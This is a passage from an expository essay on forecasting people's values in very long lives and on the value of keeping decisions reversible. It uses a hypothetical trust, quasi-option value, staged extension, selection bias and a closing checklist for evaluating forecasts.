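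A confidence of 94% about Ruth's wishes at 250 would be hard to justify, since tests on real people stop at about age 105. A precise figure from an AI system might hide this lack of evidence. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that a probability can make a future seem more settled than it is. Ji argues that people who use AI to guide such decisions should admit the limits of prediction and, if the guidance fails, acknowledge and repair the alternatives they closed off.

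Since the 1970s, economists have studied the advantage of delaying a decision, which they call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay is worthwhile when a decision's outcome is uncertain, it can't be undone, and there is a chance to learn more first. Its example is a forest that could be preserved or cleared for farming. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, committing to preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn the forest's value before choosing is worth 230 on average. In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (1998), Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal study a case closer to Ruth's, in which it is uncertain what people will want.

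The information also has to arrive in time. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, in its model, keeping an alternative plan open helps only if the planner can observe, before the irreversible outcome, something that changes the best course of action. A review when Ruth is 80 won't protect her if she loses interest in bogs at 200. The trust would have to remain revocable until then.

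Revising a decision is easier if the forecast and the value judgment are separate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) recommends, where practical, building systems that preserve information and applying judgment when a choice is made. A ministry could then change its mind about the purpose of pensions without rebuilding its forecast of who will want to work.

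### Extending in stages

Staged extension combines reversible choices with new measurements. Researchers would publish a prediction of what healthy 130-year-olds will value, then compare it with the answers of the first people to reach that age. If the prediction was accurate enough, they would refit the model and use it to predict what people will value at 140. If the error exceeded a margin agreed in advance, lawmakers would postpone any new commitments that relied on the prediction.

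The robot experiment gives some support for this. On the slippery floor, the models disagreed less, but the gap between predicted and actual observations roughly doubled. Comparing predictions with results detected a change that comparing the models with one another had missed. That comparison is possible only after the event, so each stage has to be short enough that a mistake does little harm. If Ruth put 5% of her fortune into the trust every 20 years and changed her mind after the first payment, she would have lost control of only 5%.

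The first people to live very long lives may not be typical. Suppose the 10% of people keenest on long life start treatment first, and 90% of them are glad to be alive at 150, while only 50% of everyone else would be. Researchers would measure 90%, but the figure for the whole population would be 54%. They could reduce this bias by offering early treatment to a random sample of the population and recording who refuses it, though they still wouldn't know how the refusers would have felt.

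### What caution costs

Waiting harms people who will die in the meantime, and this is central to Bostrom's case for accepting some risk to get superintelligence sooner. If doctors tell an 80-year-old to come back in 20 years, the patient will probably die before then.

In the five-term example, suppose a government does nothing for the first term and then starts the renewable arrangement. If it learns nothing while waiting, its expected total is $20p + 16$, compared with $20p + 25$ if it had started at once. If it somehow learned the right arrangement while waiting, it could make that arrangement permanent for the remaining four terms and collect 40, which is better than starting the renewable version at once whenever $p$ is below 75%. But we can learn how people feel at 150 only if some people reach that age, so a government that banned life extension would mostly be waiting without learning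 anything.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the harm of delaying treatment by being cautious about commitments instead. A treatment that people can stop at any time preserves choices they would lose by dying. Irrevocable trusts and lifelong contracts are better candidates for delay.

Being cautious also requires deciding what counts as harm. Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in one direction. Economists may define irreversibility by the value of keeping options open, while environmental ethicists may mean that some losses are different in kind. If Ruth holds back her money, she can still spend it on something else at age 250. But developers may drain the bogs while she waits, and peat takes thousands of years to form. The lawyer can't call either choice the cautious one without deciding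 how much losing a bog matters compared with Ruth losing the freedom to change her mind.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

Anyone who has to rely on a forecast of values in a life nobody has lived can ask the forecaster these questions:

1. Whose values does the forecast describe, and at what age?
2. Which conditions lie outside the data, and how far outside?
3. What assumption connects the data to the new life, and what does a rival assumption that fits equally well predict?
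4. How did the model do on people its makers had left out, compared with assuming that nothing changes?
5. If several models agree, do they share data or assumptions?
6. Could the forecaster, or a system using the forecast, change people until they fit it?
7. If the forecast is wrong, who would notice, and could they still undo the decision?
8. Who loses if everyone waits for better evidence?
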